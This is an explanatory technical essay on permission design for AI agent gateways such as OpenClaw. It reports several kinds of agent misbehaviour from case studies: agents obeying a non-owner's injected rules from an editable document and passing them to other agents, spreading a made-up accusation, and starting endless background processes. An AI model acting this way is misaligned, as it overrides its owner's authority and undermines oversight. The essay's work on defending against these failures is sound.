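This access doesn't count as a vulnerability in OpenClaw, because everyone on a gateway is supposed to be inside one trust boundary. OpenClaw's security audit reports the default settings as informational, or as a warning if it finds signs that the agents serve people with different levels of trust. Ana can stop agents from reading each other's conversations, limit messages to pairs of agents she names, or turn off messaging between agents. She should block both reading and messaging for Ben's calendar agent, since it has no reason to contact her personal agent.

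### More agents or more checks

The intersection rule prevents a helper from having more authority than the agent that started it, but it doesn't limit how many helpers have that authority. If Ben's agent starts three helpers with its own permissions, four programs can put events in Ana's calendar, and a prompt injection that reaches any of them is enough to add an unwanted event.

*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) calls this authority replication and contrasts it with authority separation, where an action needs the new agent's agreement. A bank replicates authority if it hires a second clerk who can pay customers alone. If it instead hires a reviewer who must approve each payment, it separates authority and, unlike the first hire, this makes it harder for a clerk to steal.

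Chen and colleagues measured both effects in three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenCode. They listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project or reading a file of credentials, and tested 13 configurations. For each outcome, they identified the smallest groups of people and agents that could cause it. A participant scores 1 for an outcome it can cause alone, 1/2 if it needs one other participant, 1/3 if it needs two, and 0 if it can't contribute. Its overall score is the average across all 599 outcomes.

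When Codex asks the user for approval, for example, its main agent can achieve 318 outcomes alone and another 279 with the user:

(318 + 279/2) / 599 ≈ 0.764

| Configuration | Main agent | Helper agents | Human user | Reviewing model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, asking for approval | 0.764 | 0.764 | 0.233 | None |
| Codex, full access | 1.000 | 1.000 | Not needed | None |
| OpenCode, Build | 0.896 | 0.896 | 0.000 | None |
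| Gemini CLI, Yolo | 0.916 | 0.916, 0.115 or 0 | 0.006 | None |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo with model review | 0.468 | 0.468, 0.067 or 0 | 0.004 | 0.450 |

In Codex and OpenCode, every helper scored the same as the main agent, and adding helpers didn't lower the main agent's score. OpenCode's Explore helper, whose job is to look through code, could achieve all 537 outcomes that the main agent could. Helpers can be given less access, as some are in Gemini CLI. Its general helper matched the main agent, but its Investigator could do little beyond reading files, and the helper that answers questions about the program could achieve none of the 599 outcomes.

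In Gemini CLI's Yolo mode, the user has to confirm only seven outcomes. When Chen and colleagues turned on model review, the system as a whole could still achieve the same 552 outcomes, but nearly all of them required the reviewing model's approval, and the main agent's score fell by about half.

Blocking one tool can leave an agent's authority unchanged if another tool gives it the same access. OpenCode's Plan mode blocks the built-in file editor but leaves the agent a shell and helpers that also have a shell, so it can achieve the same 537 outcomes as in Build mode. Gemini CLI's Plan mode removes the shell, and the number of possible outcomes falls from 552 to 76. Ana would make OpenCode's mistake if she denied a helper the calendar tool but left it a shell that could read the calendar's login.

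These scores measure what a configuration makes possible, not how often it happens or how much harm it does, so a fall from 0.916 to 0.468 doesn't mean the agent has become half as dangerous. Deleting a harmless file counts as much as reading a password. Chen and colleagues also count a reviewer as a full participant even if it approves everything, and they note that people accept most permission requests. NIST warns that agents that ask too often teach their users to click "allow" without reading.

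For Ana, the most useful reviewer is one that an attacker can't influence with the same message that may have misled the requesting agent. If Ben's agent proposes a meeting and its own helper approves it, both may have read the same malicious email. Asking Ben to confirm is safer because he knows whether he wants the meeting.

### One agent's word about a caller

Agents also tell each other things about people. If Ben's agent reports that Ben has permission to read Ana's mail, the gateway can ignore the report and look up Ben's role. If it reports that Ben wants a meeting, the report adds nothing to the evidence in the delegation token. A warning is harder to handle because it may contain real information that isn't in any token.

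In the sixteenth case of Shapira and colleagues, the agent Doug refused to move a file for Natalie, while the agent Mira agreed to move it. Their owner, Andy, had told both agents to check their email, and they discovered the difference when they posted summaries in a shared Discord channel. Doug then warned Mira that Natalie was following the same pattern with both of them, starting with a conversation about research, then asking for a list of files, then asking the agent to move one. Doug called this social engineering. Mira asked Andy how cautious to be, then accepted Doug's stricter policy.

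Doug's warning was useful because Mira could not have known that Natalie had made the same request elsewhere. Shapira and colleagues regard the exchange as cooperative, but question whether agents should influence each other's policies this much and whether they should need their owner's approval for such changes.

False warnings can spread in the same way. The case led Shapira and colleagues to try the experiment in which Ash emailed a made-up accusation to its contacts. In another case, a researcher persuaded Ash to adopt rules from an online document that the researcher could edit. Ash later sent another agent the link without being asked, and explained the rules to it.

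It would be sensible for Ana's gateway never to grant a permission because another agent vouches for someone. It could act more readily on a warning, since refusing a request usually does less harm than granting one. But if any agent's warning could suspend a caller, Chidi could use a false one to lock Ben out. A warning about Ben should therefore go to Ana without changing his role. While she looks into it, the gateway could require her approval for any request from Ben that would be hard to undo.

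The warning should also include what happened, separately from what the agent concluded. Andy can check "Natalie asked me to move a file at 14:05" against Doug's log, but "Natalie is a social engineer" is a language model's judgement, and it doesn't become more reliable when a second agent repeats it.

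## How permissions grow over time

Ben's permissions will probably change after Ana first sets them. Scope escalation is any growth in what a caller may do after the first grant, whether or not anyone approved it. If Ben asks for the budget folder and Ana agrees, that is an upgrade. If he still has the folder a year after the budget was finished, along with others from later projects, his permissions have accumulated. If he finds a way to add folders to his own entry, that is a privilege escalation. Better checks can stop Ben from editing his own entry, but they can't stop accumulation, because Ana approved each folder.

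### Broad grants or constant questions

Ana could avoid most upgrades by giving Ben every permission he might need in the coming year. But anyone who stole his account could then use all of them, even on a day when Ben only wanted a meeting. Granting fewer permissions leaves less to abuse, but the agent has to stop and ask Ana for approval more often, which makes her more likely to approve requests carelessly.

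The best measurements come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which for a long time asked by default before running a command or changing a file. Users approved 93 percent of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97 percent according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Most commands are harmless, so these rates don't prove that users were careless.

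Anthropic tested whether people notice a harmful permission request. A research company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a prepared environment, and partway through each session it replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that they were being evaluated, but not what for. Only 143 of them, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The testers' own files weren't at stake, so people at work may be more careful. That doesn't explain the drop during a session, because the testers' files weren't at stake at the start either.

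Auto mode replaces most of these questions with a classifier, a model that checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic published this result to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. Such a classifier could supplement Ana's roles but not replace them, because whether the agent should open her mail depends on who is asking.

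People change how they supervise an agent as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved every Claude Code action in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for users with around ten sessions.

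Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but an agent that never stops to ask also gives its user more occasions to interrupt. Users most often interrupted to supply technical context or a correction, so many interruptions probably had little to do with safety. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the tool more from the start, in which case experience explains only part of the difference.

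Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people over time who had each reviewed at least ten code changes submitted by AI agents, 11,429 reviews in all. Approvals rose from 27.9 percent in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4 percent in the last tenth, while comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months.

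Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, partly because the reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less. They can't rule out that the agents' code improved, which would make quicker approval reasonable. They found that approval followed a reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, but the two are hard to separate because each reviewer gains experience as time passes. The change also wasn't universal, since 28 percent of reviewers became less approving.

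Users who are tired of permission prompts can make an approval permanent by writing a standing rule. In June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allowed some shell commands. Anthropic reports 5 percent for rules that allow any command and another 43 percent for rules that allow a whole programming language, such as Python. The language rules are nearly as broad, because a Python program can start other programs. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules but leaves them in the settings file, so they apply again when the user switches to another mode.

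Old conversations can preserve permissions too. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a study of five commercial agents, examined Claude Cowork, another Anthropic product. The study found that a new session starts without earlier permissions, but an old session reopened from the history still has them.

Ana's best option is probably to have her agent ask fewer, larger questions. Claude Code users rejected 39 percent of the plans it proposed, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. They may have rejected many plans for being wrong rather than dangerous, but they had evidently read them. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of agents' actions through its public API were irreversible. An agent with a similar mix that asked only about irreversible actions would ask about once every 125 actions. Ana would still need roles to protect her mail, because she can't take back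 a message once the wrong person has read it.

### Asking a service for more scopes

The Model Context Protocol (2026) lets an agent's software ask for more access during a task, which is known as step-up authorization. For example, if Ana's agent has a token for reading documents on an outside service and she asks it to add a comment to one, its software might need to request that extra permission.

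1. The agent's software, called the client, sends the comment with its existing token.
2. The service refuses because the token lacks a scope for commenting, and tells the client which scope it needs.
3. The client asks the login service for a new token with the old scopes and the new one.
4. Ana sees the request and approves or declines it.
5. If she approves, the login service sends the client a temporary code. If the response names its issuer, the client has to check that name against the login service it recorded earlier, a requirement that the Model Context Protocol added in July 2026.
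6. The client exchanges the code for the new token and sends the comment again.

The Agentic AI Foundation says that a client should include the scopes it has already requested when it asks for more. Descope, which sells login software, describes the result as the union of the existing and newly required scopes. If the client asked only for the commenting scope, the new token might not let it read documents, and the next time Ana wanted one, the client would have to ask her again for a scope she had already approved.

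### Upgrading a device in OpenClaw

The Model Context Protocol leaves the decision to the login service and the user. OpenClaw also restricts who can approve an upgrade to a device that controls the gateway. For example, Ben might request administrator access from his browser after Ana has approved it for reading.

1. The gateway checks Ben's role. If its ceiling excludes the admin scope, the gateway refuses immediately, and approving the browser can't change that.
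2. If the role permits it, the gateway creates a pending request tied to the browser's signed identity. Ben keeps his existing access while he waits.
3. Someone with the pairing scope reviews the request. The approver must already hold every scope in it or be an administrator, so only an administrator can approve this one.
4. After the approval, the gateway checks Ben's role again. If Ana has demoted him in the meantime, he doesn't get the new token.
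5. If his role still permits it, the gateway replaces the browser's old token and sends the new one only to the browser that is waiting for it.

Without the condition on the approver, Dora could use her device-pairing permission to make her own phone an administrator. The second role check matters because approvals can take hours, and the approver may not know what Ana has changed since Ben asked.

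Repairs need similar care, because someone may approve one without realising how much access it restores. According to OpenClaw, a repair request that lists no scopes can inherit those of the device's old token. If the inherited scopes include admin, only an administrator can approve the request. As an exception, an owner who opens the dashboard on the gateway's own machine receives a single-use credential that can approve her browser's upgrade. This adds little risk, because someone who controls that machine can usually edit the gateway's files anyway.

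### Why a union only grows

Both procedures add scopes, and neither tells the software when a scope is no longer needed. Let S₀ be the first set of scopes and Rₙ the scopes added by upgrade n. If each upgrade takes the union, then:

Sₙ = Sₙ₋₁ ∪ Rₙ

No step in this calculation removes anything. Here is how it could work out for Ana's agent over eight months:

| Month | What Ana asks for | Scopes in the token |
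|---|---|---|
| January | Summarise a document | Read |
| March | Add a comment | Read, comment |
| May | Invite an outside reviewer | Read, comment, share |
| July | Clear out old drafts | Read, comment, share, delete |
| August | Summarise a document | Read, comment, share, delete |

Ana makes the same request in August as in January, but a prompt injection in August could also share her documents with a stranger or delete them. A role ceiling would limit how far the agent's permissions could grow, but it wouldn't remove scopes below the ceiling that the agent no longer used.

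One solution is to give each scope an end date, so that at time t the agent has only:

S(t) = { p : p has been approved and t is before p's end date }

The login service has to store a separate approval date for each scope. When the client requests a new scope, it also requests all the old ones again. If the service treats this as a new approval of the whole set, it resets every date. If scopes expire after 90 days, an agent that requested a new one every two months would then never lose any.

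The service could instead remove scopes that the agent hasn't used for 90 days. Ana wouldn't have to renew the scopes it uses daily, but she would have to approve a scope that she needs only for her annual accounts again each year.

### Escalation by changing the rules

A caller can also gain power without getting any new scope by changing the rules that decide what other people may do. Before version 2026.3.24, OpenClaw's allowlist command let callers with only the write scope do this. According to GitLab's *GHSA-94pw-c6m8-p9p9* (2026), the flaw arose because the command didn't recheck the caller's scopes before it saved the list of allowed senders.

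The caller's scopes did not change, so if Ana had checked only whether anyone's scopes had grown, she would have found nothing wrong, even though a stranger could now write to her agent. CIRCL's *GHSA-94pw-c6m8-p9p9*, a copy of the advisory, recommends requiring the admin scope immediately before the software saves the list.

Fixing the code doesn't undo earlier changes. Anyone the caller added would stay on the list, even if Ana later revoked the caller's credential, so she would have to review the list herself.

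OpenClaw's condition for approving devices suggests that, more generally, nobody should be able to change a permission rule unless they already hold every permission the change could grant. Ana should apply this principle to every place that stores her permissions, including any employer's groups that she maps to roles.

### Work that continues after a request

A request can also start something that keeps running after the gateway's check. Shapira and colleagues describe how scheduled jobs and heartbeats let an OpenClaw agent act without a new message. A heartbeat wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default and prompts it to follow a checklist in a file the agent can edit. A caller who persuaded the agent to add an instruction to that file could have it carried out up to 48 times a day without sending another message.

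The agents rarely set up scheduled jobs unless their owners told them to, and such jobs often failed until an OpenClaw update on 10 February. In the fourth case study, agents responded to a non-owner's requests by starting background processes with no stopping condition. An owner's instructions can also leave out a stopping condition. When the researchers told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, it kept answering messages it had already answered, because nobody had told it when a message was finished.

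The gateway should store the name of the person who requested each job, the permissions it needs and the date it ends. Before every run, it can look up that person's current role and cancel the job if the role no longer permits it. If Ben had asked for a daily summary of the shared folder, the summaries would stop when Ana removed his access. A process started from the shell is harder to control because the gateway may have no record of it. Running the shell in a sandbox helps, since the gateway can shut down the sandbox and everything in it.

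In the tenth case study, mentioned earlier, a researcher who was not Ash's owner persuaded Ash to follow rules in an online document that the researcher could edit. Because Ash kept the rules in its memory, the researcher could change the document later without persuading Ash again. The gateway would have had no new message to check, and the changed rules could affect work that Ash's owner had requested.

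*Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) classifies this type of attack as persistent memory rule injection and warns that poisoned memory can influence an agent long after the source has disappeared. A link to an editable document has another weakness, because the text can change after an owner inspects it.

A safer memory would store a fixed copy of the text and the name of the person who supplied it. The gateway could then load a non-owner's rules only in that person's own conversations. If Ben asked Ana's agent for short replies, the agent could remember his preference without applying it to Ana. When Ana removed a caller, she could also find and delete everything that person had added.

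### What happens when Ana demotes Ben

Suppose Ana changes Ben's role from maintainer to guest and removes the scopes she had granted to his email address. OpenClaw closes his connections and applies the guest ceiling when he reconnects. How it handles unfinished work depends on how far that work has progressed.

| Under way at 14:00 | What OpenClaw does |
|---|---|
| A login or change still waiting for authority | Checks the new rules before it goes ahead |
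| Work held for Ben or delegated to a helper | Withdraws its authority, because Ben's scopes have changed |
| A run the gateway has already admitted | Lets it finish or be cancelled in the usual way, and cancels it if the access grant behind it ends |
| A child task from a session that requires a sandbox | Keeps the original creator and the sandbox requirement |

Limits on which language models a person may use also apply to their queued work and child tasks. The work must satisfy both the limits in force when the gateway accepted it and the current ones, so a helper can't keep using a model that Ana has since forbidden.

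If Ana restores Ben's scopes at 16:00, OpenClaw doesn't revive the work that lost its authority at 14:00, so Ben has to request it again. In effect, a task may do only what its caller has been allowed to do continuously since it began. If the task began at time s and P(u) is the set of Ben's permissions at time u, then:

authority(t) = the intersection of P(u) for every time u from s to t

A permission that disappears even briefly is lost for the rest of the task. A check that compared only the permissions at the start of the task with the current ones would miss the gap and let the task resume.

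It makes sense for requests cancelled by a demotion to stay cancelled when the person's scopes are restored. Ana may have demoted Ben because someone stole his laptop, and the thief may have made the waiting requests. When she restores his scopes, she is trusting Ben again, but she hasn't confirmed that every old request came from him. Even if they all did, he may have since booked a meeting he had requested, and a revived task would book it twice. The disadvantage is that if Ana demotes the wrong person by mistake, that person's legitimate requests are lost too.

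Revoking access becomes harder once a run combines several people's instructions. OpenClaw describes a case involving Codex in which input from someone who has lost access may already be mixed with other work. If certain controls are unavailable, that work can continue under the authority of the person receiving it. Keeping each caller's task separate would make it clearer which work to stop.

Ana should also check that the demotion took effect. If the gateway rejects the role configuration file because of an error in her edit, the previous permissions for reading and organising sessions remain in force. Demoting Ben also does not recover anything he has already copied.

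### How long a token should last

Ana's gateway can close Ben's connections, but permissions written in a token can go out of date just as group claims do. Another service that checks only the signature and the expiry time will accept them until the token expires. For a token that lasts L minutes:

longest period of stale authority = L minutes

renewals per day = 1,440 / L

The second formula assumes that the client works around the clock and renews each token just as it expires.

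| Token lifetime | Longest period of stale authority | Renewals per day |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 288 |
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 144 |
| 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 24 |
| 8 hours | 8 hours | 3 |

Halving a token's lifetime halves the longest delay before a demotion takes effect, but doubles the number of renewals. If Ana demotes Ben at a random moment, his token will have half its lifetime left on average.

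The login service can usually handle the extra renewals. A thousand clients with five-minute tokens would send it about 3.3 renewals per second. The bigger drawback is dependence on that service. If it failed, all the clients would lose access within five minutes, whereas with 60-minute tokens many could keep working through a short outage.

Short token lifetimes help only if the login service checks the person's current permissions at each renewal. Agents that work for hours often use a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that lets the client get new access tokens without asking the user again. Descope notes that the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol defines a standard way to request a refresh token. If the login service renewed Ben's access without checking whether Ana had removed it, five-minute tokens would not protect her.

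Ana's own gateway can mostly avoid this trade-off because it looks up Ben's role for every request. A demotion applies to his next request, however long the token lasts. An outside service could ask the issuer whether the token is still valid before taking its most dangerous actions, and rely on the expiry time for everything else.

### Expiry, review and single-task grants

Token expiry limits how long a service can act on old information, but it doesn't determine whether Ben should still have a permission. If Ana's records still list the permission, he will get it again with every new token. She needs a way to end the underlying grant.

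| Method | What ends the permission | Where it works well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | A date set in advance | A folder for a project with a known end | It can interrupt unfinished work |
| Periodic review | A person's decision | Access that someone uses for years | Nothing changes until somebody looks |
| Single-task elevation | The end of the task | Rare and powerful actions | Someone has to approve each task |

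Expiry is a safer default for upgrades than review, in line with the principle of fail-safe defaults. If Ana forgets a review, Ben keeps his access and has no reason to mention it. With an expiry date, he loses access even if she forgets, and he will complain if he still needs it.

A review can catch problems that an expiry date misses, such as Dora moving to another team months before her access expires. But if Ana reviews forty permissions every quarter and nearly all of them are fine, she may start approving the list by habit, as code reviewers seem to have done. Showing her when each person last used a permission would give her a reason to look at particular entries.

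Single-task elevation adds a permission for one task and then removes it. If Ben needs a contract from Ana's mailbox, she could let the agent open that one message for him without adding mail access to his role. This works if he asks once a month, but if he asked twenty times a day, Ana would soon face the kind of repeated approval requests under which Anthropic's testers stopped noticing dangerous commands. A narrow permission with an expiry date would then be better.

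Ana could reasonably review Ben's calendar access once a year, set access to the budget folder to expire when the project ends, and approve each task involving her mail separately.

Permissions for an AI agent could also depend on how well it performs. *Soei* (2026) proposes five levels for coding agents, from suggesting code that a human applies to merging and deploying it within a set policy. An agent reaches a higher level for a particular kind of task by passing tests. It drops back automatically if its results in later tests or real use get worse, for example after a model upgrade.

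The developer of Ben's scheduling agent could replace its language model without changing its name or login. The agent's record with the old model would then be weaker evidence of how it will behave. Automatic promotion would be harder to justify for a scheduling agent than for a coding agent, because few tests can establish that it booked the meetings people wanted. Automatic demotion needs less evidence, so if Ana had to cancel several of the agent's bookings in a week, her gateway could limit it to free/busy times until she found out why.
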